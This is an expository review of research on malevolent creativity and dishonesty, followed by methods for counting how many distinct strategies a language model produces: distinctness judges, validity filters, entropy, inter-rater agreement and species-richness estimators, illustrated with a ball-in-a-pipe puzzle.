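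Later results are weaker. *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity* (Ceballos, Sweet and Westerberg, 2026) analysed answers to the neighbour dispute from 248 American students, who had no time limit. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.13 with the number of ideas and at 0.18 with the total score, so they accounted for 2% to 3% of the variation. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, 2025), a review of the field, reports correlations from 0.14 to 0.36 across four studies.

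Even these figures may exaggerate the link with what people do. The questionnaire covers thoughts as well as actions, and in one item people report how often they have ideas about new ways to punish others. Someone who daydreams about revenge but never takes it could score high on both measures. The review includes unpublished data on a more concrete outcome, self-reported misconduct such as crime, drug abuse and bad driving. Revenge scores correlated at 0.11 with misconduct in high school and at 0.10 with misconduct in the past month, neither statistically significant. The average harmfulness of people's ideas did correlate with general criminality, such as stealing, at 0.24. The total score correlated with it at 0.18, which was not significant.

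Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues suggest several reasons why a person could score high but behave well. Participants may just be following instructions, or they may enjoy thinking about taboo subjects where it has no consequences. They may also know about tricks other people have used.

### Prison officers and inmates

The last of these reasons comes from *Criminal Genius or Everyday Villain?*, in which Perchtold-Stefan, Szabó and colleagues compared three groups of men: 140 inmates of a maximum-security prison in Romania, 122 police officers who worked in and around it, and 106 members of the public. They expected the prisoners to show the most malevolent creativity.

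The test had six disputes, but participants gave only one idea for each, because the researchers wanted to keep the procedure simple for people who were not students. Each person's score was the number of disputes for which they gave an idea that was both harmful and reasonably original, so it doesn't measure how many ideas they would have had for one dispute. Nearly a quarter of the men gave no harmful ideas, because they refused or offered peaceful solutions, and the researchers scored the other 285.

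The officers averaged 1.46, the public 1.06 and the prisoners 0.95. Only the gap between officers and prisoners, about a third of a standard deviation, was significant, and narrowly so (p = 0.046). About 79% of the prisoners had no education beyond high school, compared with 10% of the officers. The gap was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age and education (p = 0.096).

The order was reversed on the questionnaire, where prisoners averaged 9.2 out of a possible 52 points, the public 7.2 and officers 4.7. Among the prisoners, the number of crimes a man had committed correlated at 0.32 with his questionnaire score but at only 0.02 with his revenge test score. *Personality Traits as Predictors of Malevolent Creative Ideation in Offenders* (Szabó, Körmendi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of 130 inmates at the same prison, also found that more experienced offenders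 reported more malevolent ideas.

According to the 2025 review, the officers outperformed the inmates, possibly because the officers had picked up ideas by watching criminals. That is plausible, since anticipating tricks is part of a guard's job. But the study does not show that officers can list more harmful ideas than prisoners, because nobody had to make a list, and education may explain the difference in scores. Prisoners might also have held back for fear of consequences, although they were as willing as the other groups to give harmful answers. A prison sample also leaves out offenders who never get caught, some of whom may be the most inventive.

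### Restating the problem

Revenge tests tell people to be malicious, so they measure what people can think of when they try. In *Cognitive underpinnings of malevolent creativity*, Linnell and Reiter-Palmon (2026) studied whether people think of harmful ideas without that instruction. They asked 155 working adults to imagine being a data scientist whose manager treats them worse than their colleagues. Participants first restated the problem in as many ways as they could, beginning each version with "How can I" or "How should I". Then they listed creative solutions.

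Maier's participants found different ways to join the cords because they saw the difficulty differently, and the same can happen in a workplace dispute. Someone who asks how to improve their working conditions will look for different solutions from someone who asks how to retaliate unnoticed. The researchers thought restating a problem might either lead people to more options of every kind, including harmful ones, or calm them down and bring constructive options to mind.

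People who gave more restatements also gave more harmful solutions, which fits the first possibility. On average, people gave 3.3 restatements and 0.38 harmful solutions. The standardised coefficient was 0.29 after the researchers controlled for experience with similar problems and the wish to make a good impression. This is about one extra harmful solution for every six or seven extra restatements. The coefficient for original solutions was larger, at 0.41.

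Talkative people might write more of everything, so the researchers also counted how many uses each person could list for a shoe or a pair of pants. The number of restatements still predicted ideas that were both harmful and original, with a coefficient of 0.23, while the number of uses did not. This makes talkativeness a less likely explanation, but the check does not adjust for how many solutions each person offered to the work problem. Someone who took more trouble over that problem would probably have written more restatements and more solutions, including harmful ones.

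The finding also rests on few cases, because only 13 people gave any idea that was both harmful and original. Among another 150 people, who read about a nurse in an understaffed hospital, the number of restatements did not significantly predict harmful ideas (coefficient 0.14). The raters had trouble with that scenario and could not agree, for example, whether a walkout would harm patients or help them by forcing the hospital to act. The study was also correlational, so people who already wanted to retaliate may have put more effort into restating the problem.

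### From a harmful idea to an act

Most harmful ideas never lead to anything. According to Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues, an idea must first pass through evaluation, forecasting, selection and implementation, with endorsement by other people as an optional stage.

In evaluation, a person judges how original, useful or risky an idea is. This removes ideas that seem worthless, but people often judge their own ideas poorly and may discard good ones. The review gives the example of a crime writer who invents a clever fraud for a character and never realises it would work in real life.

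In forecasting, the person predicts what would happen if they acted on an idea. They may reject it because it would demand too much of them, fail or bring punishment. The cheated neighbour might think the most destructive revenge would be the most satisfying, but expect a rumour to be less risky and more likely to succeed. In unpublished data from 160 people, participants thought they would be most likely to act on their ideas if the wrongdoer had hurt their friends or family. Those with higher revenge scores were slightly more likely to say they would act if there were no negative consequences (r = 0.17). Fear of the consequences may therefore stop some of them from acting.

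Endorsement is the stage at which other people react to an idea. A plan to sabotage a supervisor may collapse because colleagues object, and a plan that needs money or helpers cannot go ahead without support. Someone acting alone can skip this stage. Approval can also push an idea forward, and original ideas may win approval more easily. In a pilot study, 21 people rated 46 pairs of aggressive acts, each pair made up of an ordinary and a creative version. They judged the two versions about equally harmful but endorsed the creative ones more, by 0.56 standard deviations. The sample is very small, and a larger study is under way.

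Selection is the decision to pursue an idea or drop it. After the 2020 revenge test, the researchers asked participants whether they would carry out their ideas in real life. Only 20 of 107 said yes, and they had lower revenge scores than those who said no. In a second sample of 79, about 7% said yes. The review also cites three studies in which people devised ways to damage a rival university's image and then rated how much they wanted to carry them out. The correlations between creativity and this desire ranged from −0.10 to 0.29. None of these results suggests that the most inventive people are much keener to act, though a single yes-or-no question is a crude measure and people may not admit to wanting revenge.

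At the implementation stage, people drop ideas that they lack the skill, resources or opportunity to carry out. By one estimate in the review, people never carry out 70% to 90% of their creative ideas in general. Harmful thoughts seem to lead to action even less often. Some stressed parents, for instance, have intrusive thoughts about hurting their babies, but very few hurt them. Revenge fantasies are also common, but retaliation is much rarer. Researchers have little direct evidence on this stage because they cannot ethically encourage people to carry out harmful plans. The review suggests using competitive games and virtual reality instead.

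These stages help explain why the number of ideas predicts behaviour so poorly. People differ greatly in how much they are willing to do, so someone who lists forty ways to get even may use fewer of them than someone who lists only two. The number of ideas would be a better predictor if everyone acted on the same share of them. The same reasoning applies to language models, although a model's training and the controls around it would filter the ideas, rather than conscience or fear of punishment.

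### Are creative people less honest?

A broader claim is that creativity itself makes people less ethical, even when nobody has asked them to think of anything harmful. In 2012, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely reported five experiments in which more creative people cheated more, and putting people in a creative frame of mind increased cheating. They argued that creative people are better at inventing excuses, so they can cheat and still think well of themselves.

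*Creativity and unethicality* (Storme, Celik and Myszkowski, 2021) combined the results of 36 studies with 6,783 participants. *More creative people tend to also be more unethical* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022) reports that the analysis found a weak positive association between creativity and unethical behaviour. The association appeared in studies that measured unethical behaviour objectively, for example by observing cheating, but not in studies where people reported their own behaviour. The near-zero correlation between ordinary fluency and self-reported malice in the 2020 revenge study fits that pattern. Storme and colleagues put more trust in the objective measures because people tend to hide their misconduct.

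In *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, Reis, Pfister and colleagues (2023) then ran a larger experiment with 450 adults in three groups of 150. One group listed uses for a pen and a bottle, another solved problems from the Remote Associates Test, and the third sorted labels by a fixed rule. Before and after this task, everyone played a game in which cheating was easy because nobody could check their answers. They thought of a number from 1 to 8, wrote it down, saw a random number on the screen, and said whether the two matched. A claimed match earned them 50 pence.

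Honest players would match 12.5% of the time. The researchers' model implies that about 27% claimed a match before the task and about 48% afterwards, so many people lied, and more lied the second time. But cheating rose by a similar amount in all three groups. Based on the published coefficients, the odds of claiming a match rose about 1.1 times as much in the two creative groups as in the sorting group (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 2.0). The experiment therefore does not support the claim, although a modest effect remains possible. Participants also took the Divergent Association Task, the test of naming unrelated words. Their scores were almost unrelated to how often they claimed a match, with correlations between -0.09 and 0.09.

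Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. The 2012 experiments that Reis and colleagues single out had about 40 to 56 people per group. In groups that small, a difference must be at least about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.23 in groups of 150. If researchers mainly publish significant results, small studies will tend to report exaggerated or nonexistent effects.

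The methods also differed. Gino and Ariely used a scrambled sentence test, in which people build sentences from jumbled words, some of them meant to suggest creativity. Studies in other fields failed to reproduce earlier findings that similar tasks influence behaviour. Listing uses for a bottle prompts creative thinking more directly, but it takes more mental effort than sorting labels. Mental effort has made people more honest in other experiments, so it might have cancelled out an effect of creativity.

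Some of the earlier data may also be unreliable. A 2014 paper by Gino and Wiltermuth seemed to confirm the link between creativity and dishonesty, but *Psychological Science* retracted it in 2023 because of fraudulent results. The retraction does not cover the paper by Gino and Ariely, and Reis and colleagues report no fault in its data, but the shared author makes independent replication more important. The meta-analysis was published two years before the retraction, so its estimate may include the 2014 results.

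Results may also depend on what researchers mean by creativity. Reis and colleagues cite a study with the same number game in which people who considered themselves creative cheated more, while people who scored higher on objective tests cheated less. The meta-analysis, however, found that how creativity was measured made no difference. In The Creativity Post's *Are Creative People More Unethical?*, researchers describe their own studies, which cast doubt on the explanation about excuses. They found that more creative people came up with more and better justifications for unethical behaviour, but equally for ethical behaviour. If creativity helps people justify both, it could make some people more honest and others less so, with little effect on average.

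Reis and colleagues chose the number game because pressing a key to claim a match takes no ingenuity, so the game tests only whether creative people are more willing to cheat. When cheating requires finding a loophole first, people who can think of more ways around a rule might still cheat more because they have more opportunities.

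## When do two plans count as different strategies?

The number of ways someone has found around a rule depends on what counts as a separate way. Maier could tell his participants on the spot that a modified solution did not count as a different one. When the list is longer and no experimenter is there to judge each solution, one scorer may count twelve strategies where another counts five.

In a puzzle from IMSc's *Brain Teasers*, a table-tennis ball has fallen into a narrow metal pipe set a foot deep in concrete. You have to get it out undamaged with only a bat, your shoelaces and a plastic water bottle. Open's *Ping Pong* gives the usual answer, to pour in water so the ball floats up. Suppose the pipe is closed at the bottom and 4 millimetres wider than the ball, the bottle holds half a litre of water, and only the laces fit inside the pipe. The table shows twelve made-up answers from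 a model.

| | Answer | Method | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pour the water from the bottle into the pipe | Pour water in | Floating |
| 2 | Tip in the bottled water until the ball comes up | Pour water in | Floating |
| 3 | Fill the pipe from the bottle so that the ball rises | Pour water in | Floating |
| 4 | Soak the laces and wring them out over the pipe, many times | Wring water in | Floating |
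| 5 | Leave the pipe open and wait for rain to fill it | Collect rain | Floating |
| 6 | Tie a loop in a lace, work it round the ball and pull | Snare | Lifting with a lace |
| 7 | Lasso the ball with a shoelace | Snare | Lifting with a lace |
| 8 | Knot the laces into a sling and get it under the ball | Sling | Lifting with a lace |
| 9 | Put chewing gum on a lace, press it to the ball and pull | Gum | Sticking |
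| 10 | Put your mouth to the pipe and suck | Suck by mouth | Suction |
| 11 | Squeeze the empty bottle, hold it over the pipe and let go | Suck with the bottle | Suction |
| 12 | Put your mouth to the pipe and blow | Blow | Air jet |

The list contains twelve wordings, nine methods and five mechanisms. Even the number of mechanisms is debatable, because sucking and blowing both move the ball with air, and someone who treats them as one mechanism will count four.

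Breadth is a count of mechanisms because that number roughly indicates how many different defences are needed to keep the ball in the pipe. Taking away the bottle prevents someone from pouring water in, but rain could still float the ball out. A drain at the bottom of the pipe would stop all five floating answers. The list of methods would be more useful to someone who can only confiscate tools and can't drill a drain.

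### Ways of drawing the line

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), one of the benchmarks of output diversity that Schapiro and colleagues used, counts two answers as different if someone who has seen one "would likely benefit from seeing the other". Otherwise the answers are functionally equivalent. For example, a story retold with new character names is equivalent to the original.

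To apply this definition to thousands of answers, they labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to recognise equivalent pairs. On the remaining 100 it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, or 71% according to the paper's appendix. A program then takes a model's answers one by one and compares each with a randomly chosen member of every existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none does. If cᵢ is the class of the i-th answer, the score for k answers is the number of different classes:

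distinct-k = |{c₁, c₂, …, cₖ}|.

For the pipe, a perfect classifier would give a distinct-12 of 5 if it grouped plans by mechanism and 9 if it grouped them by method.

The classifier compares each answer with every existing class, so it is more likely to miss a new mechanism as the list grows. If it gets one comparison in five wrong, independently each time, and there are already five classes, the chance that it counts a new mechanism as new is 0.8⁵, or about a third. The count would then be too low mainly for models with many strategies. The classifier can also fail to recognize a rewording, which creates a class that should not exist.

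Usefulness also depends on the reader. Advice to wait for rain is no help to someone with a full bottle, but it may help someone with an empty one.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that what counts as a difference also depends on the task. They sort requests into eight types and define what makes responses different for each. Pieces of creative writing differ if they vary in a creative element such as plot, setting or tone. For a question with one right answer, no difference counts. Responses to a problem-solving task differ if they use different solution strategies, which are the unit a breadth test needs.

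They then compared several measures with human judgments. Eleven people judged whether the answers in 105 pairs from GPT-4o were meaningfully different, without seeing the eight definitions. Language models given the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority judgment, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for NoveltyBench's classifier. On practical problems like the pipe, the language models scored 0.83 to 1.00, embedding distance 0.66 and the classifier 0.69.

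These results favour using a language model as the judge, though the figures for practical problems come from only 15 pairs. Jain and colleagues left out mathematical problems because the annotators lacked the training to compare solutions. In two of their three methods for producing the pairs, they told GPT-4o what kind of difference to aim for, which may have made the differences easier to spot.

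A language model works best as a judge when the unit being counted is already clear. *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues, 2025), for example, used one to group programs by algorithm. A judge told to look for different "solution strategies" must decide for itself whether wringing out the laces is a new strategy or another way to add water. Detail could also mislead the judge into counting a long and a short description of the same strategy as two strategies. Detail seems to have misled the automatic raters of uses for a shoe and a fork.

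Embedding distance takes less work. The researcher sets a similarity cut-off, and two answers above it count as the same. But closeness in meaning is a poor guide to mechanism here, as it was with Maier's pliers. A cut-off loose enough to group the rain answer with the bottle answer would probably also group sucking with blowing, so no single cut-off is likely to reproduce the five mechanisms.

Some researchers avoid the cut-off by averaging the distances between all pairs, but the average doesn't show how many strategies there are. In *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model listed 19.9 ideas per prompt with an average distance of 0.403, and Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 10.4 with an average distance of 0.464. Qwen might still have had more distinct ideas, despite its lower average distance. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) also uses the average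 distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour, which is close to zero if every answer has a near-copy.

A fixed taxonomy removes some of the guesswork. *MAxBench* (2026), which measures the variety of outputs that researchers have steered towards a concept, uses a set list of categories plus one for everything else. The categories are the same for every model, so the counts are comparable. But suppose the categories for the pipe are floating, lifting, suction and "other". The gum and the blowing both go into "other", and the count drops to four. The taxonomy lumps together the strategies that nobody foresaw, which are the ones a defender most needs to know about.

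### Giving more weight to deeper differences

Instead of choosing one level, a scorer can count differences at several levels and weight them. Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith (2003), in *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, designed such a measure for engineers. For each function that a design has to perform, the scorer draws a family tree of the ideas. They split first by physical principle, then by working principle, then by embodiment (the form the device takes) and finally by detail, such as a dimension. A branch at these levels earns 10, 6, 3 and 1 points. The variety of a set of n ideas is

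V = Σⱼ fⱼ (Σₖ Sₖbₖ) / n,

where fⱼ is the weight of function j, Sₖ the points for level k, and bₖ the number of branches at that level. A level with only one branch scores zero. In their example, eleven ideas have 2, 5, 6 and 4 branches at the four levels, which gives (20 + 30 + 18 + 4) / 11, or about 6.5.

The pipe puzzle has one function, getting the ball out, so its weight is 1. The five mechanisms are five physical principles. Floating then splits into three methods, lifting into two and suction into two, which makes seven branches at the next level. Sticking and blowing do not split, so they add nothing there. If the methods are embodiments,

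V = (5 × 10 + 7 × 3) / 12 = 71 / 12 ≈ 5.9.

The three rewordings add no branches but do count towards n. Without them, the score would be 71 / 9, or about 7.9.

Like mean originality, the score is an average, so extra ideas can lower it. A list of only two answers, pouring in water and sucking, scores 20 / 2 = 10, well above the full list's score, even though the full list has five mechanisms. Shah and colleagues report the quantity of ideas separately, and a breadth test using their measure would have to do the same.

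The formula can also put two sets in the wrong order. Ahmed, Ramachandran and colleagues report in *Design Variety Measurement using Sharma-Mittal Entropy* that critics have pointed out that it counts the same idea at several levels. Four ideas based on four physical principles score 40 / 4 = 10. Four ideas based on two physical principles, each with two working principles, score (20 + 24) / 4 = 11, although this set is less varied. In *Refined metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, Nelson, Wilson and colleagues proposed a replacement that counts only the differences between ideas, worth 10, 5, 2 and 1 points at the four levels. If each idea after the first earns points only at the level where it differs from the others, the first set earns 3 × 10 = 30 points and the second earns 10 + 2 × 5 = 20.

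Scorers still have to decide which level a difference belongs to. If they count the methods for the pipe as working principles, the original formula gives 92 / 12, or about 7.7, instead of 5.9. Ramachandran, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Is There Too Much Variety in the Execution of the Variety Metric?*, reviewed 25 papers that used measures of this kind and found that 20 gave no definitions or examples of physical and working principles.

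Ramachandran and colleagues then scored 934 ideas from 141 students twice, swapping the top two levels the second time. One example tree fell from 35 points to 30, but overall the two sets of scores agreed closely, at 0.934 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that careless labelling may not affect the scores much. But the weights are meant to count deep differences more than shallower ones, so swapping the levels should change the scores, and the close agreement raises the question of whether the weights work as intended.

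### How evenly the answers are spread

Five of the twelve answers for the pipe rely on floating and only one on blowing. Semantic entropy takes account of this. A program groups the answers by meaning, and if pᵢ is the share of answers in class i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

*HalluScan* (2026) uses this version to detect answers that a model has made up. If the classes are the five mechanisms, their shares are 5/12, 3/12, 2/12, 1/12 and 1/12, and H is 1.42. The maximum for five classes is ln 5, or 1.61, reached when all are equally common. Raising e to the power of H gives the equivalent number of equally common classes, here 4.2. If eight answers had relied on floating and one on each of the other mechanisms, distinct-12 would still be 5, but H would fall to 1.10, equivalent to three equally common mechanisms.

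*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* applies semantic entropy to MacGyver, a collection of practical problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. The model builds its solution step by step, and the researchers draw ten candidates at each step, so the entropy can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30. They add up the probabilities that the model assigned to the candidates in a class instead of counting the candidates.

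Two candidates belong to the same class if each implies the other. This test is strict enough to separate "pour in the bottled water" from "add water to the pipe", because the first implies the second but not the reverse. Entropy over these classes is therefore closer to a measure of variety in methods than in mechanisms. It also covers only the next step, so it can miss differences between plans that begin alike and differ later.

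Three annotators compared the variety of three models' solutions to 50 of these problems. Semantic entropy agreed with their majority judgment better than embedding similarity did (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 versus 0.49). Similarly, in engineering, Ahmed and colleagues found that an index related to entropy matched people's comparisons of sets of designs better than the tree measures of Shah and Nelson did, and produced fewer ties.

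As a measure of breadth, though, entropy falls when a model repeats its most common answer more often, even if the number of strategies stays the same. Rare strategies still matter for breadth because one that appears once in a hundred answers may get past the barrier. Entropy is more useful for estimating how soon someone who samples a few answers will see a second strategy.

Normalised entropies also need care, because the result depends on the divisor. Dividing the pipe's 1.42 by ln 5 gives 0.88, which measures only how evenly the answers are spread. *HalluScan* divides by the logarithm of the number of answers, which would give 0.57. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* normalises by a number of classes fixed for each prompt, so a model can raise its score by covering more classes or spreading its answers more evenly.

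### Removing ideas that would not work

Some of the five mechanisms for the pipe would fail. A validity filter counts an idea only if it respects the stated facts and could work. The gum fails because it isn't among the tools. Sucking fails because the pipe is closed at the bottom, so no air can get in under the ball to push it up. A drain would rule out floating the ball, but it might let air in and make sucking work. Pouring works because the pipe holds slightly less than half a litre. Wringing out the laces also works, but slowly.

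The rest are debatable. Waiting for rain breaks no rule, but some scorers would not call it a solution. The lace has to fit past the ball through a gap of 2 millimetres on each side. Blowing can make a table-tennis ball hop out of an egg cup, but this pipe is a foot deep. A scorer who accepts only answers 1 to 4 finds a breadth of one, while a scorer who also accepts the rain, the laces and the blowing finds a breadth of three.

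The filter can reverse the order of models. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, showed this with 108 open-ended programming tasks, where a computer can do the judging. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two programs are the same if they return the same outputs throughout. One of their scores for K programs is

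(number of different behaviours among the valid programs) / K.

A Llama base model, trained only to continue text, looked more diverse by embedding distance alone than two versions with further training, but very few of its programs ran. When only valid programs counted, models trained on people's preferences scored higher than base models because they wrote many more valid programs, even though those programs were more alike. In a hypothetical example, a model with 10 valid programs out of 100, all behaving differently, scores 0.10, while one with 60 valid programs out of 100 and 30 different behaviours scores 0.30.

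The MacGyver results show a similar reversal. Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, had an average entropy of 2.19, equivalent to about nine equally common classes, and GPT-4o had 2.08, equivalent to about eight. But judges rated only 20% of Vicuna's final solutions feasible, compared with 82% of GPT-4o's. If the same percentages applied to the classes, Vicuna would have fewer than two feasible classes and GPT-4o between six and seven. This estimate is rough because the judges rated finished solutions, not the candidates for each step.

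Those judges were a panel of three GPT-4o agents that discussed each solution. On 50 solutions, the panel matched the majority vote of five human annotators 84.7% of the time. A single GPT-4o prompt matched it 65% to 67% of the time, and the same panel built from the smaller GPT-4o mini matched it 55% of the time. Individual annotators matched the majority 80% to 85% of the time, but these rates are somewhat inflated because the majority included their own votes.

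The paper warns that such a panel may reject unorthodox solutions that would work, because it judges by what the models already know. Nobody tested the solutions. This bias is serious when measuring breadth, since the filter is most likely to remove a strategy that no one has thought of before. Testing or simulating the doubtful strategies would help where possible, and researchers can report the rest separately.

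### Agreement between judges

If two judges apply the same rules, their agreement shows how far the count depends on who does the scoring. Researchers can again use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The strict scorer accepts four of the twelve answers for the pipe, and the lenient scorer accepts nine. They agree on seven answers, accepting four and rejecting three, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.58. Two scorers who accepted answers at random at the same rates would both accept 4/12 × 9/12 of them and both reject 8/12 × 3/12, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.42. Kappa is 0.29, which is low, and the two breadth scores differ by a factor of three.

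Judges of distinctness compare answers in pairs, and chance agreement on pairs can be very high. Twelve answers make 66 pairs, of which only 14 share a mechanism. A judge who called every pair different would agree with the table on 52 pairs, or 79%, but would find no duplicates and have a kappa of zero.

With more than two judges, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale. In the study by Jain and colleagues, annotators gave the same label 90% of the time, but alpha was 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement. In the MacGyver study, three people judged 55 pairs of candidate steps, deciding whether one step implied the other. Their average kappa was 0.61, and for one pair of annotators it was 0.49. The best automatic classifier matched their majority on 78% of the pairs of steps. No program can be much more reliable than the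 human labels it is tested against, so researchers have to make the definition more precise before they improve the classifier.

### What to report with a count

Design researchers have used variety measures for more than twenty years, yet according to *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity* they still lack a clear method for deciding when two ideas differ. Until one exists, two breadth scores are comparable only if the reports behind them give the same details:

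- **The task.** The full text of the puzzle, with every fact and tool that a valid answer has to respect.
- **The procedure.** The model and its settings, the prompt, and the number of answers, including whether they came from one list or from separate samples.
- **The unit.** A definition of "different", with an example of two answers that count as one strategy and two that count as separate.
- **The grouping.** Who or what compared the answers, with the cut-off, categories or instructions, and the order of comparison if it affects the result.
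- **The filter.** Who judged validity, what they did with doubtful answers, and the count before and after.
- **The agreement.** A chance-corrected figure for validity and another for distinctness, with the number of items behind each.

Publishing the answers also helps, because others can then regroup them. A report on the pipe might then read: "One list of twelve answers contained nine methods and five mechanisms. A strict judge accepted one of the mechanisms, and a lenient judge accepted three. The kappa for validity was 0.29."

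## How many strategies would a model list if it were asked without end?

The twelve answers to the pipe puzzle contained five mechanisms, but a thirteenth might have added a sixth. A count from a fixed number of samples leaves out every strategy the model would have produced later, so it understates the total. People easily overlook this because, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out, they tend to mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in a forest, and researchers have borrowed their methods to study ideas, software and language models.

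### The saturation curve

A saturation curve plots the number of distinct strategies found so far against the number of samples. It starts out steep because the first sample always adds a strategy. It soon bends as the common strategies begin to repeat, and eventually runs almost level because nearly every sample repeats an earlier strategy. The slope at any point is the chance that the next sample contains a new strategy, and the height at which the curve levels off is the total number of distinct strategies the model would list.

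Suppose a model picks at random among 100 equally likely strategies. After 100 samples, the chance that any given strategy has not yet appeared is (1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the model would have listed only about 63 of them. In practice, models produce some strategies more often than others, which slows discovery further. If the second most common answer appears half as often as the first, the third appears a third as often as the first, and so on, ten samples will miss at least one answer on average when there are five or more possible answers, according to a calculation in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025).

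Yang and colleagues observed the start of such a curve when they repeated their test of mathematical strategies on 20 of the 80 problems. Counting a strategy once for each model that found it, the four models found 144 strategies in the first run, 23 more in the second and 10 more in the third, for a total of 177. A single run noticeably understated what some models could do. DeepSeek, for example, found 28 of the 55 human reference strategies in the first run and 38 over all three.

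The curve levels off when a model runs out of strategies it is likely to give in reply to that prompt, which can happen before it has found every strategy. After three runs, even the best model had found only 39 of the 55. In an extreme case from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a model produced 4,000 research ideas, of which only 200 were not duplicates, and by the end new batches added almost nothing.

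### Two estimates from the rarest answers

Most of the information about the strategies that have not appeared comes from those that have appeared only once or twice. If every strategy has come up ten times, there are probably few left to find. If half of them have come up only once, there are probably many more that haven't come up yet.

Let n be the number of samples, S the number of distinct strategies seen, and f₁ and f₂ the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. I. J. Good published the first estimate in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample is new is

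f₁ / n.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why it works. We can set aside each sample in turn and check whether its strategy appears among the other n − 1. If it does not, that sample would have been new had it come last. This holds for exactly those samples whose strategy appeared once, so their share is f₁/n.

Anne Chao's estimator, known as Chao1, puts the total at no less than about

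S + f₁² / (2f₂).

The second term estimates the number of unseen strategies. To derive it, suppose a strategy appears λ times on average in n samples. The chance that it never appears is about e^(−λ), the chance that it appears once is about λe^(−λ), and the chance that it appears twice is about λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these chances over all strategies gives the expected values of f₀ (the number unseen), f₁ and f₂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal if every strategy is equally likely. When some strategies are much rarer than others, the true total is higher than the formula gives.

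Suppose 100 samples contain 30 distinct strategies, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The chance that the next sample contains a new strategy is 12/100, or 12%. The estimated number of unseen strategies is 12²/(2 × 6), or 12, which brings the estimated total to 42.

These estimates are very sensitive to how the scorer groups the answers. Suppose the scorer fails to recognise twelve paraphrases of common strategies and counts each as a new strategy that appeared once:

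| | Correct grouping | Twelve paraphrases counted as new |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strategies seen (S) | 30 | 42 |
| Seen once (f₁) | 12 | 24 |
| Seen twice (f₂) | 6 | 6 |
| Chance that the next is new | 12% | 24% |
| Estimated total (Chao1) | 42 | 90 |

The mistake adds 12 to the observed count but 48 to the estimated total, because Chao1 squares f₁. The opposite mistake makes the estimate too low. If the scorer merges six of the twelve rare strategies into common ones, S falls to 24, f₁ falls to 6, and the estimate falls to 27.

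The estimated total also depends on how many strategies happen to appear twice. If four had done so instead of six, the estimate would be 48, and if nine had, it would be 38. If none had, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers often use a corrected version, S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which gives about 39 in the original example.

A related formula predicts how many new types a further round of sampling will find. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story behind it. In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with an alternating sum,

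118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

When the new sample is t times as large as the old one, the general formula is tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − …. It works well when t is at most 1. For larger t, the powers of t grow quickly and the estimate becomes unstable, so statisticians reduce the weight of the later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that such smoothed formulas can predict reliably up to a t roughly proportional to the logarithm of n, and that no method can guarantee accuracy much further.

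### How many ideas do people have?

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, applied this kind of reasoning to 1,368 ideas from their students, such as a service that would seat single people together on a plane. Five groups of 47 to 63 people worked on different assignments, including new ventures, products for college students costing under $50, and technology for the classroom. Each person typically gave five ideas without seeing anyone else's.

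Raters read lists of about 80 ideas and marked those that were essentially identical. Two ideas counted as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both marked them as identical. By that standard, people rarely repeated each other. The share of unique ideas was between 93% and 96% in four of the groups and 87% in the classroom group, which had the narrowest assignment.

To estimate the total, Kornish and Ulrich compared collecting ideas to fishing in a lake and throwing each fish back. If the lake holds T equally catchable fish, the expected number of different fish in N catches is

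u = T(1 − e^(−N/T)).

The classroom group had 271 unique ideas out of 311, which gives a T of about 1,100, with a 95% interval from 806 to 1,493. For the other groups, T was between about 2,050 and 2,750, with much wider intervals. Allowing some ideas to be more common than others raised the estimates by 4% to 10%.

Grouping similar ideas made a far bigger difference. When Kornish and Ulrich counted ideas that met the same specific need as one, the estimated totals fell to between 116 and 228. When they used broader categories, the totals fell to between 69 and 112, and the students had already found most of these categories. The classroom group, for example, had covered 62 of an estimated 69 categories but only about a quarter of the estimated 1,100 individual ideas. A breadth test that groups plans by mechanism would reach its limit much sooner than one that counts every variant.

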